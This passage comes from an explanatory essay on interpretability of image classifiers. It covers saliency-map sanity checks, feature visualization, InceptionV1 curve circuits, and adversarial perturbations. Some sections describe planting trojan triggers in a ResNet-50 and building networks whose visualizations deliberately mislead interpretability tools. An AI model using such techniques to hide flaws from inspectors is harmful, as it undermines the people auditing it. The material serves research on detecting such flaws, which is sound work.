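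Wherever the cut-off has set the activation of the edge detector from the first section to zero, the gradient is zero too, although a large enough change to the pixels would activate the detector. One common variant multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value. Another, called integrated gradients, starts from a baseline picture x̄, usually all black, and gradually turns it into the photograph *x*:

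score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ on the way from x̄ to x)

Here *S* is the class score. For the edge detector, *S* is the activation, and at the boundary between dark and bright the three columns of pixels have the values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The methods score each pixel as follows:

| Method | Left column | Middle column | Right column | Sum over all nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
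| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients from black | −0.08 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

As the patch brightens from black, the detector and its gradient stay at zero for the first sixth of the way. For the other five sixths, the gradient has the values in the first row, so its average is 5/6 of those values. The scores from integrated gradients add up to 2.0, which equals the detector's activation.

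Other methods alter the gradient calculation, which runs backward from the class score to the pixels. Guided backpropagation replaces negative values with zero at every unit along the way. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, weights each channel (the activations of one grid of weights at all positions) by its average gradient, and adds the channels into a coarse map of regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation to get finer detail.

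### Heat maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layer that computes the class scores. After each stage they made new heat maps of the same photographs.

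When the researchers randomized parts of the network, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized, so their maps can't be showing what the network learned in training.

In the maps that integrated gradients and gradient times input produced for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several stages of randomization. But the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. A map of absolute values doesn't show this change, just as the QuocNet difference images don't show whether a pixel became lighter or darker.

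The outline remains because both methods multiply by the pixel values. A handwritten digit on a black background has a pixel value of 0 everywhere outside the strokes. With a black baseline, every background pixel therefore scores 0 whatever the network's weights are, so the digit appears in the map even if the network is untrained.

Even without this multiplication, a random convolution can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that applies one three-by-three grid of weights, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active, meaning above zero. In a uniform area the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. It changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. An edge-detection program, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar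 to some of the heat maps.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on digits and pictures of clothing after shuffling the labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than guessing on new pictures. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes. The researchers thought an analyst could also mistake the integrated gradients maps of such a network for legitimate ones.

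The plain gradient passes both tests, but it is hard to read. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) describes the gradients of ordinary networks as very unstructured and barely related to the image, though they are clearer in networks that resist adversarial examples. The maps that look most like explanations may therefore get their appearance from the photograph.

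Defenders of heat maps object that the result of the randomization test depends on the pictures used. If a photograph contains only one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name a digit and another to name a shape. Each trained network's maps highlighted the object that network was trained to name, and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as well as the plain gradient did. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticizes the original test.

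These results are compatible because guided backpropagation can depend on the network enough to pick out one of two separate objects, yet reveal little about which details of that object matter. An adversarial perturbation usually leaves the objects where they were, so an explanation of its effect would need to identify those details.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original test to HiT, a new image network designed to make the role of each image patch easier to interpret. Randomizing HiT's weights changed its maps substantially, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes too far. The test can rule out a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good, because a map can depend on the weights and still give the wrong pixels the highest scores.

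### The same label with a different heat map

A heat map can also change when the label doesn't. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for perturbations that would do this:

maximize D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value and the same label for x + δ

*I* is the heat map, *D* measures how different two maps are, and δ is the perturbation. The method resembles projected gradient descent, but each step moves the picture in the direction that changes the map most. The researchers ran 300 steps on each of 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the 1,000 most important pixels, another shifted the map's center of mass, and a third moved importance to a chosen region.

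Changes of at most 8 brightness levels are invisible to people, leave the labels the same and barely affect the network's confidence, but they can produce completely different maps. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the researchers moved the highest scores from the truck to a cloud above it. The attack worked on the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a third method, DeepLIFT, though integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate.

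Even after random changes of 8 levels, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 on average. This figure overstates the change, because pixels in a noisy map can easily trade places with their neighbors, and the overall shape of the maps didn't change much. The deliberate attacks did change the overall shape.

The cause is the way the gradient varies from one picture to the next. For a small perturbation δ,

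change in the gradient ≈ Hδ

where *H* is a table of the rates at which each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel value changes. For a classifier that computes a single weighted sum, *H* is zero and the gradient is the list of weights, so the heat map is identical for every picture. Such classifiers still have adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with their 3s and 7s. A stable heat map therefore doesn't mean that the label is stable, and Ghorbani's pictures show that a stable label doesn't mean that the heat map is.

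Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is fragile, not the heat map method, because the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one. The calculation is correct, but the map is still a poor guide for a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy if it points to different places in two scans that look the same and get the same diagnosis.

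One remedy is to train the network differently. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks on digits altered to disturb the networks' heat maps. The maps became considerably more stable, and clearer even for unaltered digits. But digits are much simpler than photographs, and the maps describe the network trained this way rather than the original one.

### Synthesizing a picture of a bell pepper

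A feature visualization isn't tied to any photograph. The program starts with random noise, calculates the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, *a*, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise it:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂x

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image synthesized to raise the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network labels the image "bell pepper", but a person sees only fine-grained noise. The procedure is the same as for an adversarial example, except that it starts with noise instead of a photograph.

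As with the panda, tiny changes to all the pixel values can add up to a large change in the score, and nothing in the procedure favors changes that form a pepper. *Feature Visualization* (2017) names another likely cause, the steps in which a network slides its grids of weights across the picture. AlexNet's first grids are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so each grid covers a pixel away from the border four, six or nine times, depending on where the pixel is. This uneven coverage leaves a repeating pattern in the gradient, which the program copies into the picture.

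To get a readable picture, researchers maximize a(x) − R(x), where *R* is a penalty for unnatural pictures. The penalty may apply to very bright pixels or to large differences between neighboring pixels. Other methods blur the picture slightly at each step, or move, rotate and resize it at random so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

With such constraints, the "bell pepper" picture shows several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned only local details, such as shiny green skin, or also learned the whole shape, which the procedure fails to draw. A program that changes pixels separately can easily raise the score by adding pieces.

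A stronger constraint uses a second network, called a generator, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The program adjusts the list instead of the pixels, which produces more natural colors and more coherent objects. But the generator has learned from photographs what objects look like, so a well-formed pepper could reflect what either network has learned.

The same score, with the same weights, can therefore yield noise, pieces of pepper or a more coherent picture, depending on the constraints. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum from no constraint, which produces an adversarial example, to the strongest possible constraint, which produces a photograph from the collection. It also acknowledges that when the constraint is learned, it can be hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the constraint.

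*Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, a forum post, raises the concern that the noise might contain features the network really uses and that people can't see. The post gives two reasons to be less concerned: one prominent project mostly just moved, resized and rotated the pictures, and the noise might be a by-product of the sliding steps. These reasons only partly address the concern, because even if the noise comes from the sliding steps, the unit responds to it strongly, and an adversarial perturbation can exploit that response.

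### Networks built to give misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network whose visualizations have nothing to do with how it handles photographs. They started with GoogLeNet, which they call by its other name, Inception-V1, and chose two units in the last layer. One unit, *F*, responds to feathers and the other, *D*, to donuts. They added a small classifier, *E*, that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image, and combined the three into a new unit:

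A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

The constant *k* is larger than any activation. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* responds to feathers. A visualization starts as noise and looks artificial at every step, so *E* stays at 0 and the program produces an image of a donut. The researchers also made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa by replacing the donut unit with a different pattern.

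They did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The small loss came from the classifier *E*, which was right 99.49% of the time. A second method needed no classifier, because synthesized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added weights that have no effect until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly the same visualization, and the accuracy didn't change.

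Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They synthesized an image for each class and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesized images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, which means that the activations for a synthesized cat resembled those for a photograph of a cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

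This is stronger evidence than the tampered networks provide, because it concerns a network that people study. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a synthesized cat needn't have realistic colors or textures, but the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The test covers only visualizations of the class scores, so it doesn't show that pictures made for units in the middle of the network are equally unnatural.

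Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even a perfect visualization guarantees very little about a unit's activation on other inputs. Suppose one unit computes *x* and another computes *x*¹⁰, where *x* is between 0 and 1. Both have their maximum at 1 and their minimum at 0, so their visualizations are identical. But at 0.9, the first unit's activation is 0.9, near its maximum, while the second's is about 0.35, closer to its minimum. Knowing that a unit's activation always rises with *x* doesn't help, because this is true of both units. Knowing a limit on how steeply the activation can change does help if the limit is small, but the limits calculated for AlexNet are enormous.

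The proof concerns only what visualizations can guarantee, so they may still usually be informative for the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, but they advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend combining them with photographs and other methods.

### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If a visualization explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet. Participants studied example images for one of the network's units, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The experiment compared synthesized images with the older method for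 naming a unit, which uses photographs that activate it strongly.

Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing units whose visualizations looked especially clear made no significant difference.

The argument for synthesized images is that they separate causes from things that merely occur together. If dog faces always have eyes, photographs can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each, placed where it lowered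 the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

| Task | No example images | Synthesized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating of two photographs | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with only one example image | not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Choose the less harmful of two covered squares | 60% | about 67% | about 66% |

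People were right 60% of the time without any examples, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. Synthesized images raised this by only about seven percentage points, and photographs helped just as much. The supposed advantage of synthesized images in showing causes didn't appear in the one experiment designed to measure it.

Larger networks are no easier to understand by this measure. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for all nine. Scores were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Synthesized images helped people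 more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one, but still less than photographs did.

The 80% score dropped when Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by replacing the two most extreme photographs in the question with slightly less extreme ones, from around the top and bottom 1% of activations. Scores fell sharply with photographs as examples, and nearly to chance with synthesized images. So the pictures help people recognize a unit's very strongest responses, but not slightly weaker ones. Even the scores on the easier test are probably somewhat inflated by the flaw that Colin and colleagues found in this kind of test.

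Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the networks might already be understandable with a method nobody has found yet. Their experiments also assume that features correspond to single units rather than to directions that combine many units.

### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether tools can reveal a flaw in a whole network. They trained a ResNet-50 to make 12 specific mistakes, called trojans, each of which has a visible trigger. To plant one, they put the trigger into a small share of the training pictures, or found pictures that already contained it, and changed their labels. Four examples show the range:

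| Trigger | Wrong label | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A smiley emoji pasted into any picture | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| A strawberry pasted into a picture of a red wolf | goose | 92.0% |
| Any picture redrawn in the style of elephant skin | ice cream | 100% |
| A real fork in any picture | cicada | 30.8% |

The test of heat maps was the easier one because the pictures already contained a pasted trigger, which a good map should have highlighted. Casper and colleagues tried 16 methods, and most struggled to do better than an edge detector.

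The other tools had to synthesize the trigger without seeing it. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two new ones, and showed ten images from each to 100 people. Each person chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method raised the average share of correct answers above 50%, and none worked in general for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. Showing people the images from all nine methods at once gave the best average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

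Feature visualization of the class scores was among the worst methods when it built images out of waves and among the best when a small network generated them. Both versions tried to activate the same output units, so the difference came from how they constructed the images. Evidently, the constraints on that construction can determine whether a real cause becomes visible. Visualizing units inside the classifier was less useful than visualizing the class score, probably because the classifier recognizes a trigger through many units together.

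*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a follow-up contest set a new record on the original 12 flaws, where the previous best was 49%. The network also contained four secret flaws, such as a spoon that produced the label "lawn mower". Two of the five entries identified all four triggers. Style triggers remained hard to identify.

Both winning entries compared the tampered network with an ordinary one, so they could look for what had changed. There is no copy of AlexNet without adversarial examples to compare it with. Casper and colleagues point out that planted flaws may be much easier to find than natural ones, because the network learns such a strong association. They also deliberately chose triggers that people would recognize, whereas a perturbation that makes a network classify a bus as an ostrich may not resemble anything people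 can name.

### Using the tools on two near-identical photographs

Comparing gradient heat maps of a bus and of the altered copy that AlexNet labels "ostrich" doesn't reveal why the label changed. Any difference between the maps may be unrelated to the label, because Ghorbani's image pairs have different maps and the same label. The label can also change while the maps stay the same, as happens in a classifier that computes a single weighted sum.

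Integrated gradients can do better if the baseline is the original photograph instead of a black image. Each pixel's score is then its change multiplied by its average gradient between the two pictures, and the scores add up to the total change in the "ostrich" score. In the edge detector, making the right column 0.01 lighter and the left column 0.01 darker gives each of those six pixels a score of 0.01, and together these scores account for the entire rise from 2.0 to 2.06.

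For AlexNet, this would be a correct account with 150,528 entries. It would improve on the difference image, which contains no information about the network. But if the perturbation came from a single fast gradient sign step, all the changes have the same size, so the map is roughly a copy of the gradient's absolute values. In an ordinary network, those values also look like noise. The map would show which pixels mattered, but not which features they changed or why the gradient has those values.

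A feature visualization depends on the network and not on the photograph being classified, so the picture for "ostrich" is the same for the bus and its altered copy. To use visualizations, an experimenter would first have to find which units' activations changed and then look at the pictures for those units. The methods that make these pictures readable suppress fine-grained patterns, which make up most of the perturbation. A readable picture for "ostrich" might show feathers and a long neck, neither of which is visible in the altered bus. Without those methods, the picture would probably be as unreadable as the perturbation.

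## InceptionV1's curve detectors: a computation explained down to its weights

Heat maps and synthesized pictures don't show how a network's weights turn pixels into an activation. To find out, a group at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), the network that labeled the altered panda a gibbon. Their most thorough explanation covers ten units that respond to curves.

### Features, circuits and universality

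*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in activation space and which people can understand. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. The paper calls these claims deliberately speculative and compares them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's first two claims survive in modern biology, but his third was badly wrong.

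A weight is hard to interpret unless we know what the units at both ends detect. For example, one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. It has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its grid and from wheel detectors in the lower part, so we can predict that a picture with the wheels above the windows should activate it less.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues called the evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four networks, including AlexNet. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds evidence from a vision transformer, a very different design that compares patches of a picture with one another instead of sliding grids of weights across it. There too, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and line and curve detectors then combine into a more complex detector.

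### What activates a curve unit

The ten units are in 3b, an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one angle, and together they cover nearly all angles. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tests them in several ways, concentrating on a unit called 3b:379.

Feature visualization always produced curves, even when the researchers set it to favor varied images. Cammarata also labeled more than 800 photographs by hand, taken in equal numbers from each part of the unit's activation range, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. Cammarata sorted them into four groups: curves at the angle the unit detects, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle, and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit's activation fell as the next unit's rose.

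They also drew curves from scratch, which let them vary the radius, orientation and color separately. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Corners were a harder test, because the units might respond to any shape in the right orientation. A corner activated a unit when one of its sides lay along the curve the unit detects, and the activation grew as the corner became rounder.

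The evidence from weak activations is less convincing. Curves and imperfect curves account for only 55% of 3b:379's total activation across ImageNet. *Curve Detectors* attributes much of the rest to labeling errors, because synthesized pictures of what had activated the unit revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But these pictures show what activates the units in the previous layer that contribute to 3b:379, and many of those units are line and curve detectors. The pictures would therefore tend to show curves even if the photograph contained none.

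### Assembling a curve from edges

The units in 3b receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier unit to each later one. When the two units respond most to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of the curve at the points where they should be. Earlier units that respond most to the opposite curve connect to it with negative weights at the same points.

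Suppose an arc passes through five positions, the weights there are +1 for matching pieces and −1 for opposite ones, and the bias is −2. With these invented numbers, four pictures give:

| Picture | Matching pieces | Opposite pieces | Sum with the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole arc | five at 0.9 | none | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Arc with two positions covered | three at 0.9 | none | 0.7 | 0.7 |
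| Straight line touching the arc | two at 0.5 | none | −1.0 | 0 |
| Arc turned upside down | none | two at 0.9 | −3.8 | 0 |

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces this pattern back to the pixels, and Rohin Shah summarizes the result in the Alignment Newsletter. The first units detect edges at various angles, much like the three-by-three edge detector in the first section. Later units combine these edges into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into the curves detected in 3b. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next unit detects.

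The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but many repeat. A unit for curves that open downward and a unit for curves that open to the left have nearly the same weights, rotated by 90 degrees. Shah estimates that such symmetries reduce what a person has to understand to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 weights.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

To test their account, one of the researchers rebuilt the circuit in a blank network, setting the weights by hand without looking at InceptionV1's values. The researchers then showed both networks the same drawings of curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-built units "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and angles.

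The copy's hand-set weights detect the shape of a curve, but Shah notes that the copy didn't handle colors and textures as well as the original. InceptionV1's curve units respond in much the same way whatever the color, brightness or texture, which is a large part of what makes them useful for photographs.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, considers the work a mechanistic explanation as philosophers of biology use the term. The researchers broke a system into parts, found what each part does and reassembled the parts into a working model. Rabiza takes the success of the copy as a sign that the description matches the trained circuit. But two different programs can produce the same outputs, so a working copy proves only that the described method is enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method comes from its weights, which have the pattern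 the method requires.

Together, the two kinds of evidence pass tests that a heat map does not. The account of the curve units predicted their responses to drawings that were in no training set, whereas a heat map of one photograph doesn't predict the response to the next one. Some heat maps also hardly change when the weights are randomized. An account of the weights would no longer hold in that case, because it predicts the effect of each change to them. In the table above, for example, reversing the signs of the ten weights would make the unit respond to opposite curves instead.

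*From Approximation to Emergence* gives four signs of strong evidence for a circuit: restoring its activations restores a behavior, removing them destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the results hold for new examples. The hand-built network is such a replacement, and the drawings are new examples. But the behavior here is the activation of ten units in an early layer, not the label the network gives an image.

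### Ten units, and months of work

Ten of the 480 units in layer 3b are curve detectors. Their circuit contains less than 1% of InceptionV1's nearly 7 million weights. Most of the network's layers come after 3b, so a complete account of the curve detectors would still not explain most of the computation that produces a label such as "panda" or "gibbon".

The researchers initially expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They argue that this isn't typical, because feature visualizations and the photographs that most activate a group of units usually make its basics clear within seconds. These quick impressions are much weaker evidence, though, because the same kinds of pictures helped Zimmermann's participants far less with slightly weaker responses than with the strongest ones.

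Computers can find circuits faster than people can. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a program that takes one label at a time, such as "ostrich", and removes the AlexNet connections least important to it. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of a score for how well the reduced network stands in for the original. But the program doesn't explain what the remaining connections do. Five percent of AlexNet's 60 million weights would still be 3 million, and nobody has explained each of them.

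Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are a more basic obstacle. Unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out the explanation that it detects a subtle property shared by all three, because the feature visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. A positive weight from this unit to a later one could therefore mean that cats, cars or both count as evidence for what the later unit detects. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

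InceptionV1 has a car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has units.

### Curve units can be fooled too

The curve detectors aren't robust, even though we understand them. When Cammarata and colleagues varied only the radius and angle of their drawings, they found barely perceptible changes that moved the activations by several standard deviations. In *Curve Detectors*, they call the units "fragile and non-robust" and expect to find worse weaknesses when individual pixels are changed, since there are far more ways to do that. The same fragility appears as early as the network's second layer, in its edge detectors.

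The short description of the circuit doesn't predict this, because if a unit adds up pieces of a curve, a change that leaves every piece visible should leave the activation about the same. The description covers the large weights, but Olah and colleagues mention many smaller ones whose role they don't understand. A perturbation spread over the whole picture may well work partly through these smaller weights, because small contributions in the same direction add up. If so, an explanation of how the circuit responds to adversarial photographs must include weights that one can safely omit for ordinary photographs.

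*Curve Detectors* proposes attacking single early units and tracing the effect back through the circuit to the pixels, which is possible because only a few layers separate these units from the pixels. This would be a much smaller problem than explaining why a whole network changes its label.

### A baseball turns a whale into a shark

An earlier study of InceptionV1, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), predicted a change of label from the network's internal features. The researchers recorded the list of activations at one random position in each of a million photographs, then used a program to arrange the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and used feature visualization to draw a picture of each average. They also estimated which labels each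 cell supported.

They then compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". The picture for one of the shark cells resembled the red stitching on a baseball, and that cell supported the label "baseball" most strongly. Apparently the same feature responds to the stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues therefore predicted that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network more likely to label it a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

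Two other comparisons led to similar predictions. A shiny metal shape that supported "steam locomotive" also supported "scuba diver", presumably because it resembles an air tank. The researchers therefore added a locomotive to a picture of a snorkeler. Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan made the label "wok" more likely, though this patch worked less well.

In a larger test, the researchers tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the predicted label in about 40% of the photographs, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that the patches weren't working merely by covering part of the original object. They had chosen comparisons that looked promising, and they state that many others yield no such patch. Patches designed by optimization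 are far more effective.

Still, a person looked inside the network, identified a weakness and confirmed it with ordinary photographs. The feature visualizations only suggested the hypothesis, which is how Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them.

The baseball is easy to explain because people have a word for it. The same picture of a baseball works on many photographs of whales, it occupies one corner, and the feature it activates responds to something visible. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022) compares such attacks to the false eyes on a ringlet butterfly's wings, which startle different predators in different surroundings. An invisible perturbation usually lacks these advantages. It covers the whole picture, its parts have no names, and an optimizer computes it for a particular photograph.

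Added text is another change to an image that we can name. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, labels an apple "iPod" if someone tapes paper reading "iPod" to it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds the circuits through which added text changes a vision transformer's answer, and weakens the text's contribution only at the connections in those circuits.

The Alignment Newsletter also reports an experiment in which Stanislav Fort tested stickers and invisible perturbations against each other on CLIP. Stickers with the correct label raised CLIP's accuracy on a collection of tiny photographs from 87% to 100%. An invisible perturbation could still change the answer with the sticker in place, and a new sticker then changed it back, so the answer depended on which change came last. To find out why, Fort tried perturbing only the sticker, or everything except the sticker, but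 the results had no clear pattern.

### Attempts to trace an invisible perturbation

Nobody appears to have traced how a large image network's weights process an invisible perturbation, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves. The closest attempts have found where in the network the perturbation's effects matter.

Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a Stanford course project, used InceptionV1 itself. They altered 256 photographs so that the network gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label. They then ran the altered photographs through the network again, each time restoring one unit to its activations for the original. For each unit they measured

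share restored = (G after restoring − G altered) / (G original − G altered)

where *G* is the original label's score minus the wrong label's score. On average, the most important unit restored about a fifth of the difference. If *G* was 10 for the original photograph and −10 for the altered one, restoring a fifth would bring it to −6, and the wrong label would still win.

For the 256 photographs, 184 different units came out as most important. That number fell to 54 when Rathi and Yu used one photograph with 256 wrong labels, and to 87 when they used 256 photographs with one wrong label. The most important unit therefore depends on both the photograph and the wrong label.

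They also searched for small groups of connected units. Most had two or three members, and together these restored about 26% of the difference on average. In one case this changed "ox" back to "wooden spoon", with a probability of 99.83%. The groups again differed between photographs.

Almost all the important units were in the later layers, but this doesn't establish Rathi and Yu's conclusion that the early layers treat the two photographs alike. The later layers receive the picture only through the earlier ones, so any difference between the photographs must have passed through those first. If that difference consisted of small changes in many early units, restoring one of them would have almost no effect, while a single later unit could have combined many of the changes. Restoring whole early layers, or increasingly large random groups of early units, would test this possibility.

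*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extracts two circuits from a small ResNet for one photograph of a bird and its nearly identical adversarial copy. One circuit is mathematically guaranteed to be robust to the perturbation. The two images differ most below the bird, and the guaranteed circuit contains a first-layer filter that the other lacks. The paper suggests that this filter may help stabilize the signal in the altered region. This is a tentative reading of four filters on one picture, and it doesn't explain how the later layers turn the change into a different label.

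Two 2025 papers look for a general cause instead of tracing one image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* both propose that perturbations exploit features whose directions overlap, so that changing one also changes another. In the second paper, researchers forced an image classifier to represent its classes in only two dimensions, and the overlap between classes strongly predicted the pattern of an attack. The prediction was weaker with ten dimensions, where the classes overlapped less.

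## Networks trained only on the perturbations

A perturbation that makes a network label a bird "cat" may exploit a quirk of that network, or it may add a faint pattern that occurs in ordinary photographs of cats and that the network has learned to use, though people don't notice it. In the second case, another network should be able to learn something about cats from the perturbations alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and the second network did learn.

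### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. They rescale each feature so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

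A useful feature is also robust if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each picture:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two classes of pictures differ in only two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is just 0.05. A perturbation may change either measurement by up to 0.2. After rescaling, the definitions give:

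| Measurement | Usefulness | Largest loss from a perturbation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large but variable | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Faint but consistent | 0.89 | 1.79 | −0.89 |

The sign of the faint measurement alone gives the correct class for 98% of pictures, compared with 84% for the large one. The most accurate weighted sum of the two therefore gives the faint measurement 40 times as much weight. For a typical picture of the first class, this sum is 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering only the faint measurement, by 0.2, reduces the sum to −3 and changes the label.

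Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network trained this way will rely on the faint measurement. That measurement reliably separates real pictures of the two classes, unlike the faint direction in Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary.

### Mislabeled pictures, correct answers

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes. They first trained a ResNet-50 normally. For each training photograph, they then chose a target class and used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that pushed the network's output toward that class. The perturbation's length was at most 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.3 gray levels per pixel value.

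Next they replaced each photograph's label with its target class, so a picture that anyone would call a bird might now be labeled "cat". They trained a network from scratch on only these pictures and labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

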